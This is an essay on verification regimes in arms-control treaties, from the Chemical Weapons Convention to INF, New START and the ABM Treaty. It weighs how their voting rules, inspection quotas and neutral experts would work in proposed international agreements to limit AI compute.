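Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. The council can do so only within 12 hours of receiving the request, by a three-quarters majority of all its members, and if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state to be inspected can vote. Preparations continue while the council decides.

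The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the opposite default, so an inspection takes place only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it. The treaty is not in force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it, but its inspection rules are complete (CTBTO, 2023). A request must rest on data from the treaty's own monitoring stations, on information from a state's national technical means, or on both. The accused state has 72 hours to explain itself, and the council must decide within 96 hours of the request. Here too, the accuser and the accused may speak but not vote. If the council approves the inspection, the team must arrive within six days of the request.

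A simple formula shows how much difference the default makes. If n members can vote and a decision needs q votes, the number of members who can block it is

n − q + 1,

because once that many withhold their votes, only q − 1 are left.

Suppose the accuser and the accused both have seats on the relevant council and so cannot vote. The test-ban council then has 49 voting members, and an inspection needs 30 yes votes, so 49 − 30 + 1 = 20 members can block it. They need not defend the accused in public, since abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. The chemical council has 41 members, of whom 39 can vote, and stopping an inspection takes three quarters of all 41, or 31 votes. So 39 − 31 + 1 = 9 members can ensure that the inspection goes ahead, and they too can do this by abstaining or staying away. A major power that wants to stop an inspection of itself has 12 hours to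 find 31 governments willing to call the request frivolous or abusive.

Barring the accusing and accused states from voting accomplishes less than the default does. Under the test-ban rule, not voting has the same effect as voting against an inspection, so the accused loses nothing by being barred. The accuser loses a vote and has to find 30 others instead of 29. In the chemical weapons council, barring the accused does weaken its position, because it removes a vote that the accused would certainly have cast to stop the inspection.

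Once a test-ban inspection has begun, the team sends a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless 26 members, a majority of the whole council, vote within 72 hours to end it. If the requesting and inspected states do not vote, 24 of the other 49 members can keep it going. Drilling needs 26 votes in favour, and so does an extension of up to 70 days beyond the normal 60. The negotiators evidently thought the decision to enter a country needed more support than the decision to stay. It would be dangerous to copy the clause that no state has to accept two inspections at the same time. A government with two hidden clusters of a thousand chips each could let inspectors spend 60 days at one while the other finished a run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

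The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran settled disputes over access in a third way, by a vote among the negotiating parties. These were, as listed in *If Anyone Builds It*, the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany, the European Union and Iran. If Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could not agree on access to a suspected site within 14 days of the agency's request, a joint commission of the eight had seven more days to decide, by consensus or by five votes. Iran then had three days to carry out the decision. Iran could vote, but blocking a decision took four members, and Iran, Russia and China made only three. The four Western states and the European Union could therefore outvote them if all five agreed.

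That majority depended on the United States, which left the deal in 2018. Seven members remained and the threshold was still five votes, so Iran, Russia and China could together block a decision. An AI treaty with a small council would face the same risk. A voting rule that looks safe at signature can give the accused state a veto if one of its opponents later withdraws.

The Iranian timetable of 24 days would also be slow for AI. In that time, the thousand-chip site could complete about 8 × 10^23 operations, four fifths of a forbidden run. Delay was more tolerable in Iran's case because uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find long afterwards. A computer whose storage has been wiped after a run leaves much less evidence.

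### The exemption for nuclear-weapon states

The IAEA can request a special inspection when a state's explanations and the routine visits leave the agency unsatisfied. It asks for access to further information or places, and if the state refuses, the agency's Board of Governors can decide that access is essential and urgent. The Board has 35 members, none with a veto, and takes most decisions by simple majority, so if all of them vote, it takes 18 to approve and 18 to block.

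A favourable decision may achieve little, as the best-known case shows. Scher and colleagues recall that the agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea after member states supplied intelligence about undeclared plutonium. The Board backed the demand in February 1993. North Korea refused and in March announced that it would leave the NPT. Other governments learned a good deal from the refusal, but the inspectors did not get into the two sites they had asked to see.

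The United States and China would not even have needed to refuse, because the NPT obliges only states without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards, its system of accounting and inspection. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council. Each has instead made a voluntary offer that lists some civilian facilities, and the agency chooses a few of them to inspect. The American offer excludes everything of direct significance to national security. President Lyndon Johnson announced it in 1967, largely to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and it was never meant to catch the United States in a violation.

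The same arrangement for AI would be the easiest for Washington and Beijing to accept. Each could offer a few commercial data centres, where inspectors could practise with the new sensors and network taps. Neither would have to open a military computing centre or an undeclared building. The Board's voting rule would not matter for those closed sites, because the Board would have no authority to send inspectors there. Anyone who proposes "an IAEA for AI" should therefore specify whether the two leading countries would be inside the inspection system or, like the nuclear powers, mostly outside it.

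### The two MIRI councils

Both MIRI drafts put the United States and China under the same inspection duties as everyone else. They differ on who can say no.

In the If Anyone Builds It draft, a majority of the fifteen-seat council can approve a challenge inspection. The council consists of the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected members. If the draft means a majority of the whole council, approval takes eight votes, and eight members can block it. An American request to inspect a site in China could pass with the votes of the United States, Britain, France and five elected members. The draft does not bar the states concerned from voting, so China could vote against the request, but China and Russia would need six elected members to join them to block it.

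China and Russia would need fewer allies to block an inspection by staying away than by voting against it. The council has 15 members and cannot act unless two thirds of them, ten, are present. If China, Russia and four elected members stayed away, only nine would remain and the vote could not take place. A clause under which an inspection goes ahead if the council fails to meet would close this loophole.

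In the revised text of Scher and colleagues' agreement, the two-member council must approve a challenge inspection by consensus. Either country can therefore block an inspection of itself or of an ally. Adding members would not change this, because any single member can block a decision that requires consensus. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection as their model, but that convention lets an inspection proceed unless 31 governments object, while their agreement lets one council member stop it.

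Scher and colleagues concentrate power in a small council partly because it can act and change the rules quickly. But the consensus rule also lets a host legally refuse an inspection. Under a majority rule, a host that lost the vote and still kept inspectors out would be breaking the treaty, and the others could respond to a plain and public breach, whereas a host that votes no under consensus is using a right the treaty gave it, and the accuser is left with its original suspicion. The best argument for the consensus rule overlooks this difference. It holds that the veto only formalises what is already true, since nobody is going to force a way into a Chinese or American data centre. Scher and colleagues also call challenge inspections a critical function of the agreement, which is hard to square with letting the most likely targets decline them.

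In both the majority draft and the consensus draft, the inspected state and the accuser must each approve the members of the inspection team. Neither MIRI draft sets a deadline for objections, so a host that had lost the vote, or had agreed to an inspection in principle, could keep rejecting inspectors. The treaty's staff are to keep lists of approved inspectors, which would solve the problem if each state had to raise its objections in advance. Under the chemical convention, a state can strike inspectors off the list beforehand but not after it has received notice of an inspection.

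If nobody obstructs them, inspections under both drafts are much faster than under the older treaties. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the call for an inspection. In that time, a thousand H100s at 40% of full speed could perform about 3.4 × 10^22 operations, a thirtieth of a forbidden run. Officials may watch the site during those hours and check the people and vehicles leaving it. But the 24 hours start only when the inspection is called, and the inspection clauses set no deadline for the council's decision. The drafts could easily add one, such as the 12 hours in the chemical convention or the 96 hours in the test-ban treaty.

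The table compares the rules. It assumes that both states concerned have seats and that the whole IAEA Board votes.

| Agreement | Members who can vote | Votes needed | Members needed to stop an inspection | Can the accused stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 39 of 41 | 31 to stop it | 31 | No |
| Test-ban treaty (not in force) | 49 of 51 | 30 to approve | 20 | No |
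| Iran deal, before the US left | 8 | 5 to approve | 4 | No |
| IAEA special inspection | 35 | 18 to approve | 18 | No, but nuclear-weapon states are exempt |
| If Anyone Builds It | 15 | 8 to approve | 8, or 6 who stay away | No, unless it keeps rejecting inspectors |
| Scher and colleagues, revised text | 2 | 2 to approve | 1 | Yes |

After a veto under the last of these rules, the two countries would still run their own intelligence efforts, and the technical staff would still have to give both of them every declaration and all monitoring data, unfiltered. The United States could watch a suspicious Chinese building from above and compare what it saw with the register of chips, but no inspector could go inside to see what the building contained.

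### Why no one has asked for a chemical challenge inspection

The strongest of these rules on paper is the chemical convention's, but no state has ever used it. In its first seventeen years, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carried out more than 5,000 inspections in 86 countries, none of them because one party had challenged another. States have nevertheless made many accusations. Cuba, for instance, accused the United States of violating the convention at the US base at Guantanamo Bay, but did not request an inspection there.

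Syria is the most revealing case because the evidence was strong and the accusers were powerful. On 7 April 2018, a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people. A week later, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, since they knew enough about the sites to bomb them and therefore enough to complete a request.

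To stop an inspection, Syria and its ally Russia would have needed the votes of 31 council members. Nine to eleven members could have let it go ahead, depending on whether the requesting and inspected states had seats. The votes were therefore not the obstacle, and the history of the Barzah research centre near Damascus, one of the three targets, suggests some of the reasons for holding back.

In November 2016 the OPCW's council ordered inspections of Barzah twice a year. The secretariat gave notice on 19 January 2017 of a visit ten days later. Syria postponed it, citing security, and admitted the team on 25 February, more than five weeks after the notice. The inspectors did not see every area, although the council had called for unfettered access. After the second visit, in November 2017, the OPCW reported no banned chemicals in the samples and no activity that broke the convention. Greengarden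 still thinks it quite likely that the site held chlorine, since chlorine is legal to possess for ordinary purposes and Syria had had ample time to move it. So by April 2018 Washington had reason to expect that another inspection would find nothing and would make its accusation look false. These were not challenge inspections, which would have been quicker, but a challenge inspection carries the same risk for the accuser, because a clean report helps the accused state even if it had five days to remove the evidence.

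An accuser also has to hand over its information, and the accused may work out from it whether the source was a satellite, a tapped telephone or an official. The accused can respond by requesting an inspection of the accuser, which is a serious concern for countries with sensitive military laboratories. The United States dislikes the idea enough that the law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception, so an American refusal on that ground could be legal under American law and still break the treaty. Governments can also take less confrontational steps, such as asking for clarification or for technical help from the secretariat. The longer the inspection procedure goes unused, the more hostile the first request will look, and analysts have warned for years that the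 procedure could lose its power to deter.

All of this would weigh more heavily between the United States and China. Evidence of a hidden AI site would often come from an informant or an intercepted message, the sources that governments least want to expose. If the United States requested an inspection, the building might be empty when the inspectors arrived, and China could respond the same week by requesting an inspection of an American laboratory. A well-designed voting rule removes one way of blocking an inspection, but it does not help if the parties are afraid to request one.

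More frequent inspections might make each one less offensive. Both MIRI drafts allow up to twenty challenge inspections a year in each country, and if a party used most of its twenty every year, its requests would soon seem routine. But thousands of commercial buildings could hold a thousand chips, so inspectors would depend on intelligence to tell them where to go. Under the consensus draft, either country could block an increase in the limit. The larger problem is that both drafts require credible information about dangerous activity before each visit, so every request would still be an accusation. START avoided this by giving the United States and the Soviet Union quotas of visits to declared bases, which their own officials could make without alleging a breach. Scher and colleagues count hundreds of on-site inspections in START's first few years.

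## Reciprocal inspection between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other without a council or an international staff. Under reciprocal inspection, each side's officials visit the other's sites, with equal rights and an equal yearly quota of visits. They report to their own government, which compares their findings with its satellite images and decides whether the rival is keeping the treaty. If the two governments disagree, they can take the matter to a joint commission, but nobody has the authority to rule on it.

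Three arms control treaties relied on reciprocal inspection between rivals. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. START I, signed in 1991, reduced long-range nuclear forces, and New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads.

### Lists, notice and quotas

The rivals began by exchanging data so that inspectors had claims to test. Under INF, each side told the other the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of its missiles and updated the figures every six months, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987). The parties to New START also updated their database every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). Scher and colleagues want every party to an AI treaty to submit a new register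 of AI chips at least every 90 days, with serial numbers where they exist.

The INF inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces online, sets the rules for visits. Each government proposed up to 200 inspectors, all its own citizens, and the other had 20 days to accept or reject each name. Accepted inspectors received visas for at least two years, so the host could not delay a later visit with visa paperwork. A team of up to ten gave at least 16 hours' notice before landing at an agreed airport, such as San Francisco or Irkutsk, and named the site it wanted to see only after it arrived. The host then had nine hours to get the team there. The visit could last up to 24 hours, or 32 if the host's escorts agreed.

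A host therefore knew a day ahead that inspectors were coming, but the base they chose had at most nine hours' warning. In nine hours, a thousand H100s running at 40% of full speed could perform about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, less than a tenth of what they could perform in the five days a host can gain under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The INF timetable was so short partly because inspectors could choose only from listed sites, whose boundaries the two sides had already drawn.

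Managed access under INF depended on size. Inspectors could enter any building and open most containers big enough to hold a banned missile, one of its stages or its launcher. They could only look at and measure anything smaller from outside. They could bring radiation detectors but could not take photographs themselves. An escort took any they requested with the inspectors' own instant camera, which produced a print for each side. The size rule worked because an SS-20, the main Soviet missile under the ban, was about 16 metres long. An eight-chip AI server is less than a metre long, and three of them exceed the sixteen-chip limit in MIRI's drafts, so a similar rule would let inspectors open almost every room and cupboard in a data centre.

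INF also allowed a permanent presence. American inspectors lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors beside a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, according to *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* in The Moscow Times. They watched the gates for up to 13 years and could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a relevant missile, but they did not enter the plants. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for monitoring chip factories. Watching the gates would suit a factory better than a data centre, because new chips have to leave by truck, while a finished model can be sent over a cable.

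Each side had the following yearly quota of short-notice visits:

| Treaty | In force | Visits a year by each side |
|---|---|---|
| INF | 1988–2019 | 20 for three years, 15 for the next five, 10 for the last five |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 28 |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 18 |

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the INF quotas allowed each side 185 visits in total and that the inspections ended in 2001. The drop from 28 inspections a year under START I to 18 under New START was smaller than it looks. Ten of the eighteen combined two kinds of START I inspection, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Russia also had only 35 sites to inspect, while START I had covered 70 in four former Soviet republics, by the Center's count. By October of New START's second year, the Americans had made 14 of their 18 visits and the Russians 12,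 according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*.

On ten of the eighteen visits each year, inspectors could pick one missile and count its warheads. If a state had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles and the inspectors chose at random, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.9^10, or about 35%, after one year and 12% after two. *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that Edward Warner, who represented the Defense Secretary in the negotiations, told senators that this kind of risk would deter cheating. Detection within two years was soon enough for nuclear arsenals, since neither side could gain much from a few extra warheads when the other had more than a thousand. The same pace might be too slow for an AI treaty, because a forbidden training run might take only a month.

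The number of sites is another difficulty. Under New START, eighteen visits a year to 35 sites meant each site could expect a visit about every two years. If a country declared 300 data centres, covering them all at eighteen visits a year would take almost 17 years, and matching the New START rate would take about 154 visits a year. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring continuous monitoring at every declared cluster and letting the treaty's staff order a country to move its chips into fewer buildings.

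None of these quotas would have helped much against a hidden data centre. START I's suspect-site inspections shared a quota of 15 a year with visits to check declared data, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They covered only plants that the two sides had listed, where one side might secretly assemble mobile missiles. Inspectors could not visit an unlisted building unless its owner agreed. Reciprocal quotas are a good way to check a register, but an AI treaty would also need challenge inspections for unregistered buildings.

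### How New START ended

The United States and Russia agreed to stop their New START inspection visits during the Covid-19 pandemic. In the second half of 2022 the United States tried to restart them, but Russia refused. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, though his government promised to stay within the limits on weapons. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United States called the suspension unlawful and found Russia in breach of its duty to admit inspectors. The United States also withheld its own data and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

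The loss of inspections soon limited what Washington could establish. An American assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Satellites can be used to count silos and submarines, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone, which inspectors used to check.

In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty's end, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government sent no reply, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that the United States would seek a new and modernised treaty instead. Trump wanted China included. The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints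 on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026) reported that China refused to negotiate because it has only a fraction as many warheads as the United States or Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentioned reports that Washington and Moscow had agreed to keep talking about a successor. For the time being, the two countries had no binding limits or inspections.

A major power thus stopped the inspections without a vote or a veto, for stated reasons that had little to do with the inspections themselves. The other side could retaliate only by closing its own sites, which meant losing the information it most wanted. The INF Treaty ended differently. Its inspections stopped on schedule in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty lapsed that August (Congressional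 Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019). More visits to the old missile sites might not have settled the dispute over the missile, but the two governments had gone more than a decade without any.

### Argentina and Brazil, and the Antarctic

Argentina and Brazil combined mutual inspection with a joint agency. Both had built uranium enrichment plants outside international inspection. Their presidents toured each other's plants in 1987 and 1988, and in 1991 the two countries set up the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants, but while on duty they work for the agency, not their governments. Each country appoints two of the four members of the agency's governing commission, so neither can outvote the other. If one country seriously breaks the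 agreement, the other may suspend or end it and inform the United Nations.

Since 1994 the IAEA has inspected the same plants and drawn its own conclusions, so other countries need not rely on what two neighbours say about each other. Brazil still kept some secrets by putting screens around the centrifuges at its Resende plant. In 2004, after months of dispute, it agreed with the IAEA on a way to account for the uranium without showing the machines in full. That agreement is encouraging for AI, where hosts would also want to prove what a machine had produced without showing how it worked. But Argentina and Brazil had been on better terms for several years before the first inspection, and neither had nuclear weapons to protect.

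The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 goes much further. It bans military activity and nuclear explosions on the continent and lets any consultative party send observers to any station at any time. There are now nearly thirty consultative parties, which are the countries with a vote at the treaty's meetings. None needs the others' approval to inspect, and there is no limit on the number of inspections. The observers are citizens of the country that sends them, but their reports go to all the consultative parties. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this at the height of the Cold War. China has been a consultative party since 1985, and in February 2020 an American team inspected a station that China was building on Inexpressible Island. China and the United States therefore already accept inspection by rivals, though in a place where neither keeps much that matters to its defence.

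### Why access can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments accept reciprocal inspection in the Antarctic and refuse it elsewhere. The access that shows a state is complying may also show a rival how to attack or outbuild it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

In their model, one state may secretly arm and the other watches it. A deal saves both of them the cost of an arms race or a war, and the watcher uses that saving to reward compliance. The first state keeps the deal only if

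δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k.

Here S is the saving, which the cheater loses once the rival finds out. G is what the cheater gains if it finishes arming, compared with what it would get after the deal collapsed. k is the cost of an attempt, and λ is the chance that one period of cheating succeeds. If the attempt fails, the rival detects it with probability τ. δ, slightly below one, discounts the future. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

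If G is twice S and we ignore k, the condition becomes τ ≥ λ ÷ (1 − λ). If cheating has a 30% chance of succeeding in each period, monitors must catch at least 43% of failed attempts. If the chance is 40%, they must catch at least 67%. Faster cheating therefore requires closer monitoring, which is a problem for AI because breakout can take weeks.

Closer monitoring also reveals more of a rival's weaknesses, and beyond some level the monitoring state would rather exploit them than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating stays below that level. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always find a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

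Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. Weapons work could plausibly have been hidden there, but a foreign power that wanted to overthrow him would also have looked there. The CIA had penetrated the UN inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. The case also suggests that an international inspectorate is not automatically safer for the host than a rival's officials, since information from Iraq's international inspectors still reached its enemy.

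The INF negotiations were more successful. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round, it asked for access to a single Soviet production plant, with a sensor that would show only whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type. The Soviet leadership decided that its generals mainly feared embarrassment. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make such agreements possible. Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 fits that pattern.

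The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied make up almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, though the trade-off may not have caused all of it. Governments can also cite secrecy when they dislike a treaty for other reasons. But such dislike does not easily explain the INF record, because the United States had made the proposal itself and had good reason to want it to work.

### Data centres between missiles and software

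The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses look alike, and if the technology is widely used, they also learn a lot about things they weren't sent to check. Military and civilian nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, but they do only a few things, so a country that opens one gives away little about its tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe found almost no arms control agreements for technologies such as cyber weapons, which are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, a combination they call the "dead zone".

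They expect AI to end up there and call the obstacles insurmountable. They recommend rules about behaviour instead. States can judge behaviour by its effects, but only after the damage is done. Their reasoning is persuasive for military AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in the code, but less so for a limit on chips, because a large undeclared cluster breaks the limit whatever its purpose.

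An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks places large AI clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. Like silos, they are easy to see from outside, but one cluster may serve a chatbot, a research project and an intelligence agency in the same week. The article describes a hypothetical treaty that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a threshold before it begins. A monitor checking a declaration might learn how fast the host can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings the armed forces use.

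The proposed remedy is to make the compliance signal separable from the secret, a property the article calls filterability. The equipment should release only the answer to the compliance question, so that secrecy doesn't depend on inspectors' promises to ignore what they were not supposed to see. The host should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. The INF sensor at the factory gate did roughly this for missiles. Cankaya's design would attempt it for training runs, using a sealed room where both countries' computers repeat a sample of declared work. Whether any such system would hold against a hostile state is still conjecture, according to the article.

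Better analysis also lets a rival learn more from even narrow answers. A long series of them shows how often a laboratory runs experiments, and the rival can combine that with power use, hiring and satellite images. It can also keep the records and analyze them again with next year's AI. The host therefore has to guess what a rival could learn with future software from the data it hands over today. Warhead counts hardly raised this problem. It is a reason to destroy monitoring records after a fixed time, even though old records would help settle later disputes.

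Governments also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgements rather than seismologists' calculations. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. An AI treaty could likewise stall over whether each side should have ten visits or twenty, even after engineers had finished the technical work.

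The article assumes that both countries want warning of each other's progress. Even with filterability, a country that believed a short lead in AI would give it lasting dominance would have little reason to let anyone watch.

### American and Chinese inspectors in one draft

Scher and colleagues' draft would let inspectors from rival countries block work as well as observe it. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Either could refuse or demand changes, and the draft does not limit the grounds. An American company would therefore need a Chinese official's approval to train even a legal translation model above that threshold. The Soviet inspectors at Magna, by contrast, could look for banned missiles but could not stop the plant from making permitted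 ones.

Each country could answer an unreasonable refusal with one of its own, and this threat might keep both of them reasonable. The threat would be weaker against whichever country had less training to do. The treaty could list a few permitted reasons for refusal and have approval take effect after a week if neither inspector cited one. This would preserve the check while removing most of the leverage a country gains from being able to refuse.

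Besides the inspectors, the United States and China would each run a separate verification effort based on its own intelligence agencies. As under START, neither government would have to trust a conclusion its own analysts had not reached, but this arrangement adds a shared technical staff. The staff must give both governments unfiltered data, including data on other countries' declared runs, which is close to the opposite of filterability. The draft offers some protection by barring inspectors from taking away data or storage devices, and by allowing more automated monitoring and less foreign access at military and other sensitive sites. The list of approved methods also helps, because code that uses only known techniques should contain fewer secrets. Training data would remain exposed, and Scher and colleagues concede that lighter rules for some sites may look unfair.

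### What two equals gain, and who is left out

For the United States and China, reciprocal inspection would solve several problems that a council creates. Visits would be routine, so neither side would need to make an accusation or win a vote to get one. Each government would have evidence from its own inspectors. A country that refused inspectors would immediately lose its own access to the other's sites.

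Losing inspections may not hurt both sides equally. Coe and Vaynman note that open societies are easier to watch without inspections, and that the United States saw this as a disadvantage against the Soviet Union. China can learn much about American data centres from company accounts, planning permits and the press, while Americans have fewer such sources on China. Equal inspection quotas would therefore be more useful to the United States, and it would lose more if they collapsed. It is also more likely than China to keep requesting inspections after the other side has stopped wanting them, as it did with Russia in 2022.

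Reciprocal inspection gives other countries much less information than it gives the rivals. Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany hosted American INF missiles or their support structures, and East Germany and Czechoslovakia hosted Soviet ones. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that the superpowers needed these countries' consent to inspections on their soil. But the host countries were not parties to the treaty, and inspectors could not disclose what they had learned without their own government's permission. An ally that wanted to know whether the Soviet Union was complying had to ask the United States.

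The draft by Scher and colleagues would put most of the world in a similar position. A French laboratory planning a run of 10^23 FLOP would need American and Chinese approval, while France would have no right to approve runs in California or Shenzhen. Americans and Chinese would also interview researchers in other countries and supply the auditors stationed in high-risk organisations. The two-member council could share information with other parties of its choice.

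This matters more for AI than it did for missiles, because the treaty would depend on countries outside the pair. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and neither has much reason to police its exports for a treaty whose results it cannot see. They could ask for the Antarctic rule, at least for counting chips at declared commercial sites, or for an outside inspectorate like the one that checks Argentina and Brazil. Washington and Beijing would probably object that each additional inspector could leak secrets. But without outside inspectors, other governments would have no one on site to notice if the two ever found it convenient to overlook each other's forbidden runs.

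## Clarification and neutral experts

Rivals who inspect each other can still disagree about what they saw. A sensor alarm may come from a software fault, and a new power line may supply a steelworks rather than a data center. Before other governments act on such a sign, someone has to establish the facts, so that the accused state admits them or outsiders have good reason to believe them. The two sides can try to do this by consulting each other or by asking a neutral expert, meaning a technically qualified person or panel independent of both.

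### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The best-known consultation body is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union created under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. The two countries agreed early in the talks that they would need such a body, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)*. The commission had only American and Soviet members. They discussed compliance and anything either side found ambiguous, and each government decided for itself what information to hand over.

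The ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission was good at clarifying vague wording. Podvig's *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) recounts that most early American complaints concerned ambiguities in the treaty, and that the two sides dealt with them by writing agreed statements. One of these settled what counted as "testing in ABM mode", which the treaty banned for ordinary air-defence equipment.

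In July 1983 the United States detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could also guide interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart that it violated the treaty. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking space vehicles. The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* described a leaked classified American report, which concluded that the radar could not track space launches at all.

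The matter remained unresolved. In a statement of 31 August 1988, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States complained that it had been urging Moscow for more than five years, in the commission and elsewhere, to correct the violation.

The Soviet defence minister and the General Staff chose an inland site for the Krasnoyarsk radar because it was cheaper than the legal site, near Norilsk in the far north, which had brutal weather and no infrastructure. They prepared a cover story that the radar was for space tracking. Michael Krepon gives this account in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), drawing on a book by two former Soviet experts. By 24 December 1986 a Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, had written in an internal note, now published by George Washington University, that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced the wrong way. Foreign Minister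 Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Americans only in September 1989, and to the Soviet parliament a month later. He implied that the military had misled the civilian leadership. That may be true of the first few years, but it is a poor excuse for the last three, given Katayev's note.

Outside pressure probably did more than the commission to produce the admission. In 1988 the United States declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone, and it threatened to call the radar a material breach, which would have given it legal grounds to end the ABM Treaty (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons, but his government explored several compromises first. He offered to have international staff run the radar, and an internal Soviet paper, also published by George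 Washington University, suggested dismantling its equipment if both countries gave up their right to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. Shevardnadze and the American Secretary of State, George Shultz, discussed pulling the radar down and perhaps building a space facility on the site, according to the U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*.

Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, partly blames Washington. The Reagan administration played down the commission during its first term, and public accusations of cheating made useful discussion there harder. A quieter channel might have helped with the smaller disputes, but it probably would not have produced an earlier confession about Krasnoyarsk, since Moscow had chosen the site deliberately and had a cover story ready.

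The years of questions still helped somewhat, because they committed the Soviet Union to an explanation that outsiders could test. Prominent American supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan, publicly rejected that explanation, which made the accusation harder to dismiss as propaganda. The United States also had time to wait, because the radar was visible from space, could not be moved and never went into operation. An accuser would have much less time with a thousand H100s, which can finish a forbidden training run in a month and then be moved by lorry.

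### Five choices about an expert

A treaty that provides for a neutral expert has to specify who appoints the expert, who may object, what the expert may see, whether the finding binds the parties, and whether anyone else may read it. Three existing arrangements differ considerably on these points.

| | Indus Waters Treaty | Iran nuclear deal | UN Secretary-General's mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
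| Who appoints | World Bank, after consulting both states | Each side names one member; a third is independent | Secretary-General, from experts whom states have nominated |
| Who may object | Neither state can stop the appointment | No rule for a deadlock over the third member | No state can veto an investigation |
| What they may see | Documents, and sites if the host cooperates | No right of entry | Sites, patients and samples, if the host cooperates |
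| Does the finding bind? | Yes | No | No |
| Is it public? | Largely, with redactions | No rule | Usually |

None of the three can force entry into a building, so a binding finding is not necessarily better informed than a non-binding one, as the Indus case illustrates.

### An expert whom one side has abandoned

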